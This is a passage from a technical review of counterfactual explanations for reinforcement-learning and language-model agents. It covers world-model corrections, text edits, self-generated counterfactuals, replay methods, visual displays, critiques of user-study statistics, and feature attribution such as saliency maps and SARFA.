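When a path starts with a different action, its outcome can reflect luck as well as the action, as with the ghost that turned at random. Sometimes the model also can't observe the luck. Suppose a hidden current pushes a boat off course as it heads east, and someone asks where it would have ended up if it had headed north. A world model has no data on which current the boat met, so it predicts the average over all the currents it has learned about.

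*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that more data or a bigger model can't on its own determine what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Suppose that on a motorway, braking and overtaking each end well half the time, depending on what a hidden driver does. The behaviour that makes braking end well might also make overtaking end well, or it might make overtaking end badly. Recordings would look identical in both cases, because each recording contains only one action and each action succeeds half the time. Yet if the agent braked and it ended well, overtaking would have succeeded in the first case and failed in the second.

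So an answer needs an assumption about how the action and the disturbance combine. If they act as separate forces, as a boat's engine and a current do, each has little time to alter the effect of the other during a short step. One can then take the observed outcome and add the difference that the model predicts between the two actions:

estimated outcome of a′ = observed outcome + μ(s, a′) − μ(s, a),

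where μ(s, a) is the ordinary model's prediction. Suppose the model expects the boat to reach (10, 0) if it heads east and (0, 10) if it heads north. It headed east and ended up at (12, 3), so the current must have pushed it by (2, 3). The estimate for north is (2, 13), with no new training and no explicit model of the current.

In tests on four simulated systems, the uncorrected model explained 38% to 46% of the variance in the true counterfactual outcomes, and the corrected model explained 86% to 96%. When used to search for an action that would have reached a goal, the corrected model found one in 35% to 69% of cases, depending on the system. A planner with the true simulator but no knowledge of the observed outcome, and therefore of the chance events behind it, did so in only 14% to 23%.

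The formula fails when the disturbance scales the action. For example, a worn motor might deliver half of every command, while the model predicts three quarters on average. A command of 4 then moves the system by 2, but the model predicts 3. For a command of 8, the model predicts 6, so the formula gives 2 + 6 − 3 = 5, but the true answer is 4. The formula also fails at sudden contacts, which is a problem for a display like COViz because a viewer would want to know about a near miss that becomes a crash.

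Kim and colleagues, in *Look Back*, build counterfactual world models in one of two ways. If a simulator can replay the same random events with two actions, they train on the resulting pairs. Otherwise they train an ordinary diffusion model, run it backwards from the observed next frame to find the noise that would have produced it, and generate a new frame from the same noise with another action. They acknowledge that several causal models can fit the same environment, but argue that any of them is acceptable because the choice doesn't bias the training of the policy. That argument doesn't carry over to explanation, because someone who asks whether overtaking would have ended badly can get different answers from different causal models, and only one answer is right.

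### Asking for an alternative in words

Both COViz and the boat example change a single action, and Amitai and colleagues point out that an agent can often undo one odd move. They suggest forcing a whole sequence. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, do this and let the user describe the alternative in ordinary language. Their agent controls two pumps that keep the water in connected tanks at target levels. A group of language models interprets the question, picks one of several explanation tools, runs it, and explains the resulting graphs. The user can ask for three kinds of alternative:

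- an action held for some time, such as setting a pump to 2.5 volts
- a style of behaviour, such as "more conservative"
- a different policy, such as a pump that is only ever on or off, for which a language model writes the code

For a style of behaviour, a language model turns the adjective into a number α, and the software adjusts the recorded actions:

new action = previous new action + α · (recorded action − previous new action).

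If the recorded voltages are 2, 6, 6 and 6, an α of 0.3 gives 2, 3.2, 4.0 and 4.6, which approaches 6 more slowly. An α of 1.5 gives 2, 8, 5 and 6.5, which overshoots. The slower sequence is a sensible reading of "conservative", but it isn't what a conservative agent would have done, because the recorded voltages were responses to the recorded water levels. Once the levels differ, a real agent would respond to the new ones.

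With GPT-4.1 and a few examples in the prompt, the system chose the right tool for 97.5% of the researchers' 90 test questions. In the hardest case, writing code for a new policy, adding a second language model to diagnose errors greatly reduced the number of failures. The researchers judged the explanations themselves and did not run a user study, so these results do not show that the explanations are useful. The tools show only outcomes and the importance of each input. None of them generates a counterfactual state, which is needed to answer a question such as "what would the levels have to be for you to open pump 1?"

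### When the observation is text

An agent that is itself built on a language model usually observes text, such as a list of the buttons on a web page and a record of the agent's past actions. It replies with text, which software carries out as an action. A counterfactual state is an edited version of the observed text that leads to a different action.

Text avoids some of the difficulties with images. A language model can write a fluent variant of a paragraph without any special training, and a reader can see every change. Older methods for text classifiers replace keywords one at a time, for example "terrible" with "great" in a film review, and check whether the output changes. You can instead ask a language model for twenty small edits that might change the agent's action, run the agent on each, and keep the smallest one that does. The language model doesn't have to predict the agent's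 behavior accurately, because every edit is tested on the agent.

Which change is "smallest" again depends on the definition. *CausalFlow* (2026) looks for the smallest repair to one of an agent's own steps that would have made a failed run succeed. It scores a repair mainly by how many tokens (words or parts of words) stay the same and in the same position. If each word is one token, changing "open the red door" to "open the blue door" keeps three of four tokens in place and scores 0.75. Changing it to "first open the red door" shifts every original word by one position, so no tokens match and the score is zero, although most people would call that the smaller change.

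It can also be unclear what to edit. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) examines web agents that sometimes try to use an element that isn't on the page. Corrupting the list of available actions left the agent's choice unchanged when the chosen element also appeared in its history. Editing only the visible page would therefore wrongly suggest that the element didn't matter, because the agent could still read it in its history. To remove the element completely, you would have to rewrite the history too, including the agent's own earlier actions. That edit is no longer small, and the agent might never have produced the new history.

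### Edits that models write about their own decisions

One simple method is to ask the agent itself for a counterfactual. If a language model has rated a patient's risk of heart disease as high, a user can ask it to edit the patient's description so that it would rate the risk as low. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, found that models sometimes struggle to write such an edit, and that when they do write one, their prediction for the edited text often differs from the one they claimed it would lead to.

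Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, also measured whether the edits were minimal. This is almost impossible in free text, because nobody can check every possible edit, so they used small tables with two to four features, such as a person's age and education, and turned each row into a sentence. Each table had fewer than 2,000 possible rows, so they could get a model's prediction for every row and find the closest row to the original with a different prediction.

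They measured distance as the average change across the features, with each change taken as a share of that feature's range, so the two most different rows are 1 apart. Excess distance is how much further an edit goes than the nearest row that would have worked. In the income table, ages run from 17 to 96, so an excess of 0.16 equals changing someone's age by 25 years more than necessary.

When Mayne and colleagues simply asked seven models for a counterfactual, the edits nearly always changed the model's prediction. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time in all three tables, but its edits had an average excess of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. In 46% of the cases where it had to raise a house's price, it chose the largest values in the table, with four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. That edit is valid, but the user learns from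 it only that big houses cost more.

When the prompt specified the smallest change that would work and how to measure distance, the models overcorrected. In the income table, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. The edits that still worked were close to minimal, with an excess of 0.01 to 0.02 for o3. Across all models and tables, the share of edits that were exactly minimal rose from 3% to 15%, and no model exceeded 32% in any table.

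Mayne and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the failures. The results held for other distance measures and for twenty different wordings of the prompt. Unstable predictions weren't the cause either, since 91% of one model's failed edits failed under all 50 rewordings of the prediction task. The reasoning models could compute the distance almost perfectly and still failed. In the 30 reasoning traces the researchers read from one model, it compared candidate edits carefully but never tried to work out its own predictions for them, and it wrote as if another system had made the decision. Telling it to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

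The seven models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones. But more capable models did no better in this comparison, and the suggested cause has little to do with general ability. Training rewards a model for knowing about the world, not for knowing what it would say in a separate conversation. The tables also made the task about as easy as it can be, since an agent that reads a whole web page has far more things it could change.

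*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests ten open models on judging the sentiment of a passage or whether one sentence follows from another. Besides validity and closeness, it measures how much the edited words overlap with the words people marked as the reason for the correct answer. A high overlap shows that the edit makes sense to people. But if a model relies on words that no person would mark, an edit that accurately shows this would score badly.

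For now, a self-written edit is best treated as a candidate. Running the model on it in a fresh conversation takes one extra call and shows whether the edit is valid. Checking whether a smaller edit would have worked takes many more calls, and by then the model's explanation of itself adds little to an ordinary search.

### Replaying a language-model agent

Language models usually pick each token at random in proportion to its probability, so an agent may act differently after a prompt edit purely by chance. As with the boat, the remedy is to keep the randomness the same. One common way to pick a token is to add a random number to each candidate's score and take the highest total. If the software saves those random numbers, it can reuse them to replay the choice under a changed prompt. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) uses this to show users what would have happened if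 they had worded a request differently. The method reuses the agent's recorded random numbers but has to infer the environment's from what was observed.

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* that reusing the same random numbers for each token can produce nonsensical counterfactuals. In their example, an agent in a text adventure meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. The counterfactual question is what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion. If the model gives the three option numbers the same scores in both scenes, a replay with the same random numbers will always pick 2 again, so the cautious agent becomes reckless because of how the options were numbered.

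Pona and colleagues instead base the counterfactual on the action's meaning. They give each action a label that depends on the scene, here "cautious" or "courageous". From the observed label they infer the randomness that produced it, use that to work out which label is likely in the new scene, and then choose among the actions that fit. For example, if the agent hid from the bear, it is more likely to avoid the lion, whatever the option is called. The method needs only samples from the model, and the labels can come from an expert or another language model.

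They tested this on 250 short biographies, after altering a model so that it wrote about women instead of men. The most likely profession changed in 4% of cases with their method and in 40% with token-level replay. On Reddit comments, with one word of the prompt changed, the most likely emotion changed in 2% to 5% of cases with their method and in 32% to 37% with token-level replay. These differences are large, but they partly result from the test's design, because the method uses the label to choose the text and the test then checks whether the label stayed the same. Nobody can observe what the model "would really have written", so there is no independent standard. Pona and colleagues give only illustrative cases for game-playing agents.

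The method doesn't search for a counterfactual state, because the user has to supply the new scene. The labels could still help with such a search. A user who asks why the agent didn't stand its ground is asking about courage, not about option 1, so an edit that only renumbers the list should not count as an answer.

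## Showing the change to people and testing what they learn

A missing bullet in a game frame is easier to overlook than an edited word in a sentence. Olson and colleagues therefore show three images side by side: the query state, the counterfactual state, and a version with the differences highlighted in colour. They also show a short clip of play for context.

To make the highlight, software subtracts one frame from the other, blurs the result and lays it over the picture in colour. The blur merges scattered pixels into visible patches, but it also dims the highlights on small objects. Suppose it replaces each pixel's difference with the average over a five-by-five square. If an eight-by-eight-pixel enemy disappears and each of its pixels changes by 200 grey levels, the blurred difference at its centre is still 200. For a two-by-two-pixel bullet with the same change, the blurred difference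 is at most 4 × 200 / 25 = 32. The enemy's highlight is then more than six times as strong as the bullet's, even if the agent dodged only because of the bullet.

The highlight also includes the generator's reconstruction errors. One remedy is to have the generator redraw the query state with its original action probabilities and subtract that picture instead of the original, which cancels any error that the redrawn picture and the counterfactual share.

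Highlights fail in Crazy Climber, a game in which the player climbs the outside of a skyscraper. The whole screen scrolls as the climber moves, so a counterfactual state with the climber slightly higher shifts the entire building. Almost every window edge then differs between the two frames, and the highlight covers most of the screen, even though a person could describe the change in a few words. Sparsity has the same weakness because it counts changed pixels. Software could align the two frames before subtracting them, but it would have to be designed for a game that scrolls.

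The clip matters because the agent receives four frames and can detect movement, while someone looking at a still image can't tell whether a bullet is rising or falling. Amir and Amir (2018) similarly note in *HIGHLIGHTS* that watching a self-driving car for one second reveals very little. Their Pac-Man clips last 40 steps, including ten after the moment of interest. However, *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that viewers sometimes could not tell which part of the agent's behaviour a clip was meant to highlight, a particular problem in fast games.

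### Blending the two frames with a slider

Huber and colleagues use a slider instead. With the slider at position t, from 0 on the left to 1 on the right, the viewer sees

frame(t) = (1 − t) · s + t · s′,

calculated separately for every pixel. The agent's original action and the counterfactual action stand above the picture. Dragging the slider back and forth makes the changed parts flicker while everything else stays still, so the viewer doesn't have to compare two pictures from memory. A small change is still hard to see, because a faint difference makes a faint flicker.

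The frames in between are not states of the game. If a ghost is in a different corridor in the counterfactual state, the halfway frame contains two half-transparent ghosts. The slider also doesn't show where the agent's action changes. In the four-pixel maze from earlier, the ghost's brightness at position t is 100 · (1 − t), and the agent turns right as soon as that falls below 50, just past the middle. Running the agent at each position and updating the caption would show this change, but Huber and colleagues' display gives only the actions at the two ends.

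The right-hand caption is often wrong. Each participant saw five states for each of three agents. If those 15 images were as valid as the ones in the computational tests, the agent would take the captioned action on about eight of the newer method's images and about three of the older method's.

### Choosing the moments and the foils

A game lasts thousands of steps, but a viewer will look at perhaps a dozen. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) argue in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* that a few critical states, in which it is very important to take a certain action, capture most of what matters about a policy. In such a state, a well-trained stochastic policy puts most of its probability on one action, so its entropy is low. Olson and colleagues cite this work for their own rule, which uses the policy's entropy to choose which moments to explain.

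Huber and colleagues use HIGHLIGHTS-Div, a version of Amir and Amir's algorithm. It relies on Q(s, a), the agent's estimate of the return it will get if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst actions:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), taken over all actions a.

In an empty corridor, three moves might be worth 100, 98 and 97, which gives an importance of 3. Beside a ghost, they might be worth 100, 95 and 10, which gives an importance of 90. The two selection rules can disagree about the state beside the ghost, because a policy that is almost indifferent between the two good moves may have fairly high entropy there, even though the third move would be disastrous. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure depends on how many actions the agent has, since one terrible option is enough to make a state important.

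The basic HIGHLIGHTS algorithm keeps the most important states it encounters, and HIGHLIGHTS-Div is also designed to keep them varied. Suppose a summary contains a ghost encounter with an importance of 90 and a power pill with an importance of 30, and a similar ghost encounter then occurs with an importance of 60. The basic algorithm replaces the power pill with the new encounter, because the power pill has the lowest importance in the summary. HIGHLIGHTS-Div compares the new encounter only with the most similar state in the summary, the first ghost encounter, and rejects it because it is less important, so the power pill stays in the summary.

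The moments people see affect how they judge an agent, even without counterfactual images. Amir and Amir had participants watch clips of Pac-Man agents of varying skill and choose an agent to play for them. People picked the better agent more often after seeing HIGHLIGHTS clips than after seeing random clips or the opening of the game, and the version with more varied clips improved their choices further.

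But selecting moments by importance can mislead. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that some moments, such as escaping a dangerous position, are important for almost any agent. If a good agent and a poor one both handle those moments well, their summaries will look alike. Saulières likewise notes that critical states give only a limited view of an agent's abilities. The summary may leave out the poor agent's real weakness, such as wandering in empty corridors, because no single step there is very important.

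The choice of foil also affects what viewers conclude. Olson and colleagues pick the counterfactual action that requires the largest change in the latent space, which makes a visible difference between the images more likely. Suppose the agent moves left, and a latent change of 0.3 would make it stay still while a change of 1.5 would make it move right and shoot. Under their rule, the viewer sees the heavily altered frame in which the agent moves right and shoots, and may conclude that the agent was firmly committed to moving left, when it was close to staying still.

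Huber and colleagues generated only one counterfactual for each state because they worried that several would overload people. Their rule for choosing the foil guarantees a real change of direction. Where several directions are possible, it picks one at random, which prevents the researchers from favouring the best-looking images. Participants couldn't ask about a direction of their own, which Huber and colleagues suggest is one reason they were dissatisfied.

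### Finding the agent that can't see its ship

Thirty people rated the realism of the images on a scale with a maximum of 6. The scores were 1.93 for the stripped-down generator, 4.00 for the full method and 4.97 for real frames, so the full method closes about two thirds of the gap between the worst images and the real ones. Real frames also fell a full point short of the maximum, so people doubted some of those too. Realism ratings don't measure whether an image is a good explanation, though, since a frame with a missing bullet looks ordinary.

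Olson and colleagues tested the explanations on 60 other people. Participants had to identify which Space Invaders agent was flawed; the flawed one couldn't see its own ship. One group of 30 saw generated counterfactual states, and the other saw retrieved ones, which were real frames from the recordings in which the agent took the counterfactual action. Both groups answered once before seeing the explanations and once after.

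| Type of counterfactual | Correct before | Correct after | Named the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 60% |
| Retrieved | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 17% |

Guessing between the two agents would get about 15 people right, so neither group had learned much before seeing the explanations. Afterwards, nearly everyone in the first group was right, while the second group was back at the level of guessing. Because the second group did not improve, extra time on the task cannot explain the first group's improvement.

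The percentages in the last column correspond to 18 people and five people. At least nine people who saw generated images therefore identified the flawed agent but couldn't say what was wrong with it. Some may have noticed only that one agent's images looked odd. Olson and colleagues chose different training settings for the two agents, and those settings, rather than anything to do with the ship, could have made the images look odd.

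Retrieved frames may have made people worse by misleading them about the ship. Retrieval picks the recorded frame closest to the query state inside the agent's network. The flawed agent can't see its ship, so its network contains little or no information about the ship's position, and the closest frame may show the ship anywhere on the screen. A viewer who sees the ship jump across the screen will naturally conclude that its position mattered. If so, retrieval suggested the opposite of the truth about the one object people needed to judge. But the drop from 19 to 14 could also be chance.

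The paper's statistics don't settle this. Its p-values conflict. One passage gives 0.0011 and 0.0009, and the next gives 10⁻⁹ and 0.1432. Olson and colleagues also compared the before and after answers using Pearson's chi-square test, which assumes that every answer comes from a different person, but the same 30 people answered both times.

McNemar's test suits this situation because it ignores everyone who gave the same answer both times and tests whether the others switched in one direction more often than chance would explain. The totals don't show how many people switched each way, but they limit the possibilities. In the group with generated images, at least ten people must have switched from wrong to right. If only ten did and nobody switched the other way, the exact two-sided p-value is 0.002. At the other extreme, 13 people switched to the right answer and three switched away from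 it, which gives 0.021. The improvement is significant at the 5% level in every case, but the p-value can't be anywhere near 10⁻⁹. For the group with retrieved frames, the lowest possible p-value is 0.06.

Comparing the two groups after the explanations avoids the problem, since they consist of different people. A chi-square test with the standard correction for small samples, applied to 27 of 30 against 14 of 30, gives a p-value of about 0.0009. This is solid evidence that generated images worked better than retrieved ones, but there is only weak evidence that the retrieved ones did harm.

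### Telling three strategies apart

An agent that can't see an object is an unusual case, so Huber and colleagues tested whether counterfactual states also help people understand agents that see everything but pursue different goals. They used their three Pac-Man agents, each trained with a different reward, and cropped the score and remaining lives out of the picture so that participants couldn't use them to tell which agent was doing well.

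They recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and divided them into three groups. All three groups saw five important states for each agent and the action it took in each. One group saw only this, while the other two also had a slider under each state, with counterfactuals from either the older method of Olson and colleagues or the newer GANterfactual-RL. Everyone first played the game and passed a quiz on its rules, and the two counterfactual groups had an additional tutorial and quiz.

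For each of the three agents, participants chose up to two objects that mattered most to its strategy from a list of six: Pac-Man, normal pills, power pills, ghosts, blue ghosts and cherries. They earned one point per agent, for a maximum of three, if they chose only the right object or the right object and Pac-Man. Someone who chose one object other than Pac-Man at random for each agent would score 0.6 on average.

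| | No counterfactuals | Older method | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| People in the analysis | 30 | 28 | 23 |
| Average understanding score, out of 3 | 0.80 | 1.18 | 1.65 |
| Average if everyone excluded had scored zero | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.27 |

People who saw no counterfactuals did little better than random. Those who saw counterfactuals from the newer method scored twice as high, a significant difference (p = 0.001). The newer method's lead over the older one is less certain (p = 0.038) and would not be significant after a standard correction for three comparisons. The best group still missed nearly half of the points.

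The exclusions make the results less clear. Huber and colleagues removed people who gave nonsensical answers, were much faster than average, or didn't look at any of the counterfactuals for any agent. The last rule could only remove people from the two groups that had counterfactuals, so it excluded careless participants who ignored the sliders but kept equally careless ones in the first group. The newer method's group lost seven people in total and fell below the 28 that the researchers had calculated they needed in each group.

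The last row of the table shows the results if all the excluded people had scored zero. The newer method's group would still be well ahead of the group without counterfactuals, but its lead over the older method would shrink from 0.47 to about 0.16 points, which is small for groups of this size. The exclusions are therefore unlikely to overturn the main finding, but they could change the ranking of the two methods.

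People who saw counterfactuals also had extra training and something to do with each picture, which might have made them look more carefully. All groups spent a similar total time on the tasks, which is weak evidence against this. A slider that blended each state with another ordinary frame would have been a better control.

### A one-tailed test that ran the wrong way

Huber and colleagues predicted that people shown the older method's counterfactual images would score lower than people shown none, because those images rarely change the agent's action. They tested only for a difference in that direction, and the result did not support the prediction (p = 0.953).

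The p-value of 0.953 comes from a one-tailed test, which gives a value near 1 when the difference runs strongly opposite to the prediction, as it did here (1.18 against 0.80). It isn't evidence that the two groups were equal. If Huber and colleagues had predicted a benefit, the p-value would have been about 1 − 0.953 = 0.047. A two-tailed test, which doesn't predict a direction, would have given about 0.09, narrowly missing significance. They conclude that even the older method's images gave people a better understanding. That may be true, but the test they ran could not have supported it.

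The satisfaction ratings have the same problem. People without counterfactuals gave average ratings of 3.77 out of 5 after the first task and 3.75 after the second, compared with 3.20 and 3.14 for people with the older method. Both differences are significant. For the newer method, Huber and colleagues tested only whether its group was more satisfied than the group without counterfactuals. The p-values were 0.996 after the first task and 0.967 after the second, so its group was probably less satisfied as well. A two-sided test would give p-values of about 0.008 and 0.07.

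This happened even though the newer method's group started with the most positive attitude towards AI. Participants in both counterfactual groups complained about visual artefacts, and one wrote that the images would have worked better with fewer of them. Extra mental effort may also have lowered the ratings. The group without counterfactuals had nothing confusing to rate. The same was true of the people in the COViz study who saw only clips, and they reported the highest satisfaction.

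### Understanding an agent without choosing the right one

In their second task, Huber and colleagues asked participants which of two agents should play on their behalf, first to score more points and then to survive longer. Three pairs of agents made six questions, but the researchers dropped the survival question for the blue-ghost and power-pill agents, which survive for almost the same time. The groups with counterfactuals did no better than the group without. The tests were again one-tailed, and the p-values for the newer method were 0.852 against no counterfactuals and 0.876 against the older method, so its group did slightly worse than the other two, if anything.

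The agents' average results suggest why a correct understanding wasn't enough.

| Agent | Score | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|
| Blue-ghost | 2,036 | 708 |
| Power-pill | 1,488 | 696 |
| Fear-ghost | 944 | 6,490 |

The fear-ghost agent survived by far the longest but had the lowest score. Huber and colleagues note that people often expect an agent that survives longer to collect more points. A participant could therefore correctly work out that this agent avoids ghosts and still wrongly choose it to score points. To choose well, people also had to know that eating blue ghosts earns many points, which a counterfactual state doesn't show. Telling participants what each strategy usually scores would test whether they chose wrongly because they lacked this knowledge.

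People's own impressions are a poor guide to whether an explanation has helped them. In the study by Huber and colleagues, understanding rose but satisfaction did not. *ACTER* (2024) showed participants alternative sequences of actions that would have avoided a failure. They identified the correct action in 42.6% of cases, compared with 42.2% for people who saw only which actions were to blame, but they were significantly more confident. In the coffee experiment of Singh and colleagues, however, accuracy, satisfaction and trust all rose.

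### Learning from images that don't change the action

When Huber and colleagues ran the published code, the agents took the counterfactual action on only 17% or 18% of the older method's Space Invaders images, about the rate expected from random choices. It is puzzling, then, that such images helped 27 of 30 people find the flawed agent in the flawed-agent study.

Part of the answer may be that viewers didn't need any single image to be valid. In the examples Olson and colleagues published, the ship never moves in the flawed agent's images, whatever else changes, but it sometimes moves in the normal agent's. A viewer can learn from this pattern across many images that the flawed agent's choices don't depend on the ship, without knowing what the agent would do in any of them.

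Suppose the ship moves in 30% of the normal agent's images. One image with a stationary ship means almost nothing, since the normal agent would produce one 70% of the time. If the images are independent, it would produce ten in a row about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). Highlighting the changes makes the pattern easier to notice, because coloured patches keep appearing everywhere except at the bottom of the screen, where the ship is.

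Huber and colleagues favour this explanation. Their own generator also leaves the flawed agent's ship in place, so they conclude that their images are similarly effective for finding the flaw. That is a reasonable expectation, but they did not show those images to any participants.

The puzzle may also be smaller than it looks, because the images in Olson and colleagues' original study may have changed the agent's action more often than the 17% and 18% suggest. Huber and colleagues measured these figures with a generator they trained themselves, on query states they chose at random from each action. Olson and colleagues showed people images for moments selected by entropy, with the foil that required the largest latent change. Huber and colleagues also tested each image with four copies of the same frame, which removes all motion.

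Even if the pattern explains the result, it doesn't prove what the agent sees. The generator learns which objects tend to go with which actions in the recordings, but an object can go with an action without influencing it. Suppose an agent becomes more aggressive as the enemies thin out, when the on-screen score is also higher. The generator may then change the score whenever the counterfactual action is to shoot, even if the agent has never been able to see the score. A viewer would wrongly conclude that the agent reads it. Anyone with access to the agent can check such a conclusion by changing only that object in recorded frames and running the agent on them.

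Watching for what never changes also works only for a particular kind of flaw. If an agent sees its ship but misjudges how far it can move before a bullet lands, the ship would still move in the images, and viewers would have to notice that it moves by the wrong amount. Huber and colleagues write, when introducing their Pac-Man task, that to understand a strategy people need to know both which object must change and how.

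Their own results suggest that weak images can also help with this harder task. The newer method raised the average score by 0.85 points compared with no counterfactuals. The older method raised it by 0.38 points, although its images changed the action far less often. Perhaps viewers again learned from which objects kept changing, or perhaps any second picture made them look more closely at the first.

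This weakens the common inference that explanations with better computational scores are more useful to people. Samadi and colleagues didn't run a user study for SAFE-RL, and they cite the studies by Huber and colleagues to support the claim that its explanations can help people. SAFE-RL has higher validity than GANterfactual-RL, but the experiments so far don't show that people benefit from higher validity. A direct test would take images from a single generator, run the agent on each one, and show one group only the images that changed the action and another group only those that didn't.

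## How counterfactual states relate to feature attribution

People who looked at many counterfactual images may have learned mainly which objects an agent's choices depend on. Feature attribution is meant to show this directly, by scoring how important each part of the input is. For an agent that sees images, the scores usually appear as a saliency map laid over the frame.

### Computing a saliency map for an agent

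Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur one small patch of the frame and measure how much the network's output changes. For the patch around pixel (i, j) of frame I, the altered frame is

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M,

where A is a blurred copy of the frame and M is a mask that is strongest at (i, j) and fades gradually to almost 0 about 15 pixels away. The saliency of the patch is

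S(i, j) = ½ ‖ℓ(I) − ℓ(I′)‖²,

where ℓ is the list of raw scores that the network computes for the actions before turning them into probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues do this for every fifth pixel in each direction, so a frame of 80 by 80 pixels takes 256 runs of the network instead of 6,400. They blur because a grey square would add edges and colours that weren't there before. A blurred ball in Pong is still a ball, but its position is vaguer.

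The formula counts every change in the scores, including changes that don't affect the agent's choice. Suppose the scores for left, still and right are 2, 1 and 0. If blurring a patch raises all three by 1, the patch's saliency is 1.5, although the probability of every action stays the same. If blurring swaps the scores for still and right, the saliency is 1, although left is as likely as before.

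Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed a method called SARFA to filter out such effects. It works with Q-values, the agent's estimates of the return from each action, and perturbs one feature at a time, for example by taking a piece off a chessboard. It converts the Q-values to relative values,

P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b), summed over all actions b,

and computes Δp, the drop in P for the chosen action when the feature is gone. It then leaves out the chosen action, converts the remaining Q-values in the same way, and measures how much they have shifted relative to each other with D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new list and the old one. The saliency is

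S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp), with K = 1 / (1 + D).

This is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, which is low if either is low. In the following examples, the Q-values start at 2, 1 and 0, and the agent takes the first action.

| Effect of removing the feature | New Q-values | Δp | K | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action gets worse | 1, 0, −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The chosen action gets worse | 0, 1, 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
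| One alternative gets better | 2, 1, 3 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

SARFA is designed to lower the score in the last row. In one of Puri and colleagues' chess positions, White moves a bishop to b6. Removing a black pawn from c6 would make the move to b4 more attractive without affecting the value of b6, so they consider the pawn irrelevant. But if someone asks why the bishop didn't go to b4, the pawn is a good answer. In the last row, removing the feature even changes the agent's choice. SARFA therefore lowers the scores of some of the features that a counterfactual state would change.

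Puri and colleagues showed 15 chess puzzles to 40 club-level players, with or without a saliency map for the correct move. Players solved 72% of the puzzles with SARFA's maps, 57% with no map, 41% with the maps of Greydanus and colleagues, and 25% with those of another older method. (The paper's text describes this last method as marginally better than no map, but its own figures contradict this.) Unfocused maps can evidently make players do worse. But a map of the winning move is also a hint, so the study measures how well the maps help people find a move, not how well people understand the program that chose it.

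### Two answers about the same agent

The simplified Pac-Man agent from earlier advances when 2x + y exceeds 5, where x is the distance to the ghost and y the seconds of immunity left. It is at (1, 4). For a weighted sum like this one, a common attribution score is

weight × (current value − baseline value).

With a baseline of zero, the ghost's distance scores 2 and the immunity scores 4, so immunity looks twice as important. But in the earlier search, the smallest single change that would change the agent's action was to the distance.

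Measuring immunity in tens of seconds does not change the attribution scores, because the weight rises to 10 while the value falls to 0.4, and their product is still 4. The counterfactual does change, because immunity is now the feature that needs the smaller numerical change to alter the action.

Both answers are correct. The attribution scores divide up the whole sum of 6, and immunity supplies most of it. The counterfactual concerns only the last unit above the threshold, and how much a feature has to change to remove that unit depends on its weight but not on its current value. Attribution scores also depend on an arbitrary choice of baseline. If we compare the agent's position with a typical one at (3, 2) instead of with zero, immunity scores 2. The distance scores −4 because the ghost is closer than usual, so the distance now counts against advancing instead of in favor of it.

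An attribution shows where the decision is sensitive, whereas a counterfactual state shows what change would alter it. A viewer who sees a ghost highlighted can't tell whether it would have to vanish, move away or turn blue for the agent to act differently. Blurring also can't reveal the importance of something that isn't there. An empty corridor stays empty when blurred, so its saliency is zero, even if a ghost there would make the agent turn round.

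### Necessity and sufficiency

Kommiya Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, connect the two approaches through two measures, necessity and sufficiency. A feature's necessity is how often the output changes when only that feature varies. Its sufficiency is how often the output stays the same when that feature is fixed and everything else varies. They argue that counterfactual methods search for necessary features, while LIME and SHAP, two popular attribution methods, tend to favour sufficient ones. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs near the input, and SHAP averages what a feature adds to the output over many combinations of the other features.

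Both measures depend on which alternative values we consider. Here are the results for the Pac-Man agent at (1, 4) when all values in a range are equally likely.

| Values considered | Necessity of distance | Necessity of immunity | Sufficiency of distance | Sufficiency of immunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance 0 to 5, immunity 0 to 10 | 10% | 30% | 70% | 90% |
| Within 1 of the current value | 25% | 0% | 100% | 75% |

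Immunity is both more necessary and more sufficient over the wide range, which matches the attribution scores, but the distance ranks first on both measures close to the current state, which agrees with the counterfactual. So the two families disagree partly because they cover different ranges of states around the actual one.

Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP on three data sets about income and credit. To measure necessity, they let a counterfactual search change only one of the three top-ranked features. In the German credit data, which has 20 features, the search found a counterfactual less than half the time for any of the three, but nearly always when it could change all the other 17. The second search had more features to change, but even changing all of the top three together did not always work. In a loan data set dominated by one feature, the lender's own grade,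 changing only LIME's top feature almost always produced one counterfactual.

They measured sufficiency by fixing a top feature and letting the search change the rest. For the income and German credit data, the search still found a counterfactual nearly every time, so the sufficiency scores were close to zero. This test is much stricter than the definition. If we fix the Pac-Man agent's immunity at 4, a search will find that the agent holds back at a distance of 0.5. Immunity then fails the test, even though it keeps the agent advancing for 90% of the distances in the wide range. A near-zero score shows that changing other features can change the outcome, but not that the fixed feature has little influence.

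Researchers still use these measures to check attributions. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) applies them to LIME and SHAP in oil and gas exploration and compares the resulting importance scores with what experts in the field know.

### Sets that fix a decision and sets that can flip it
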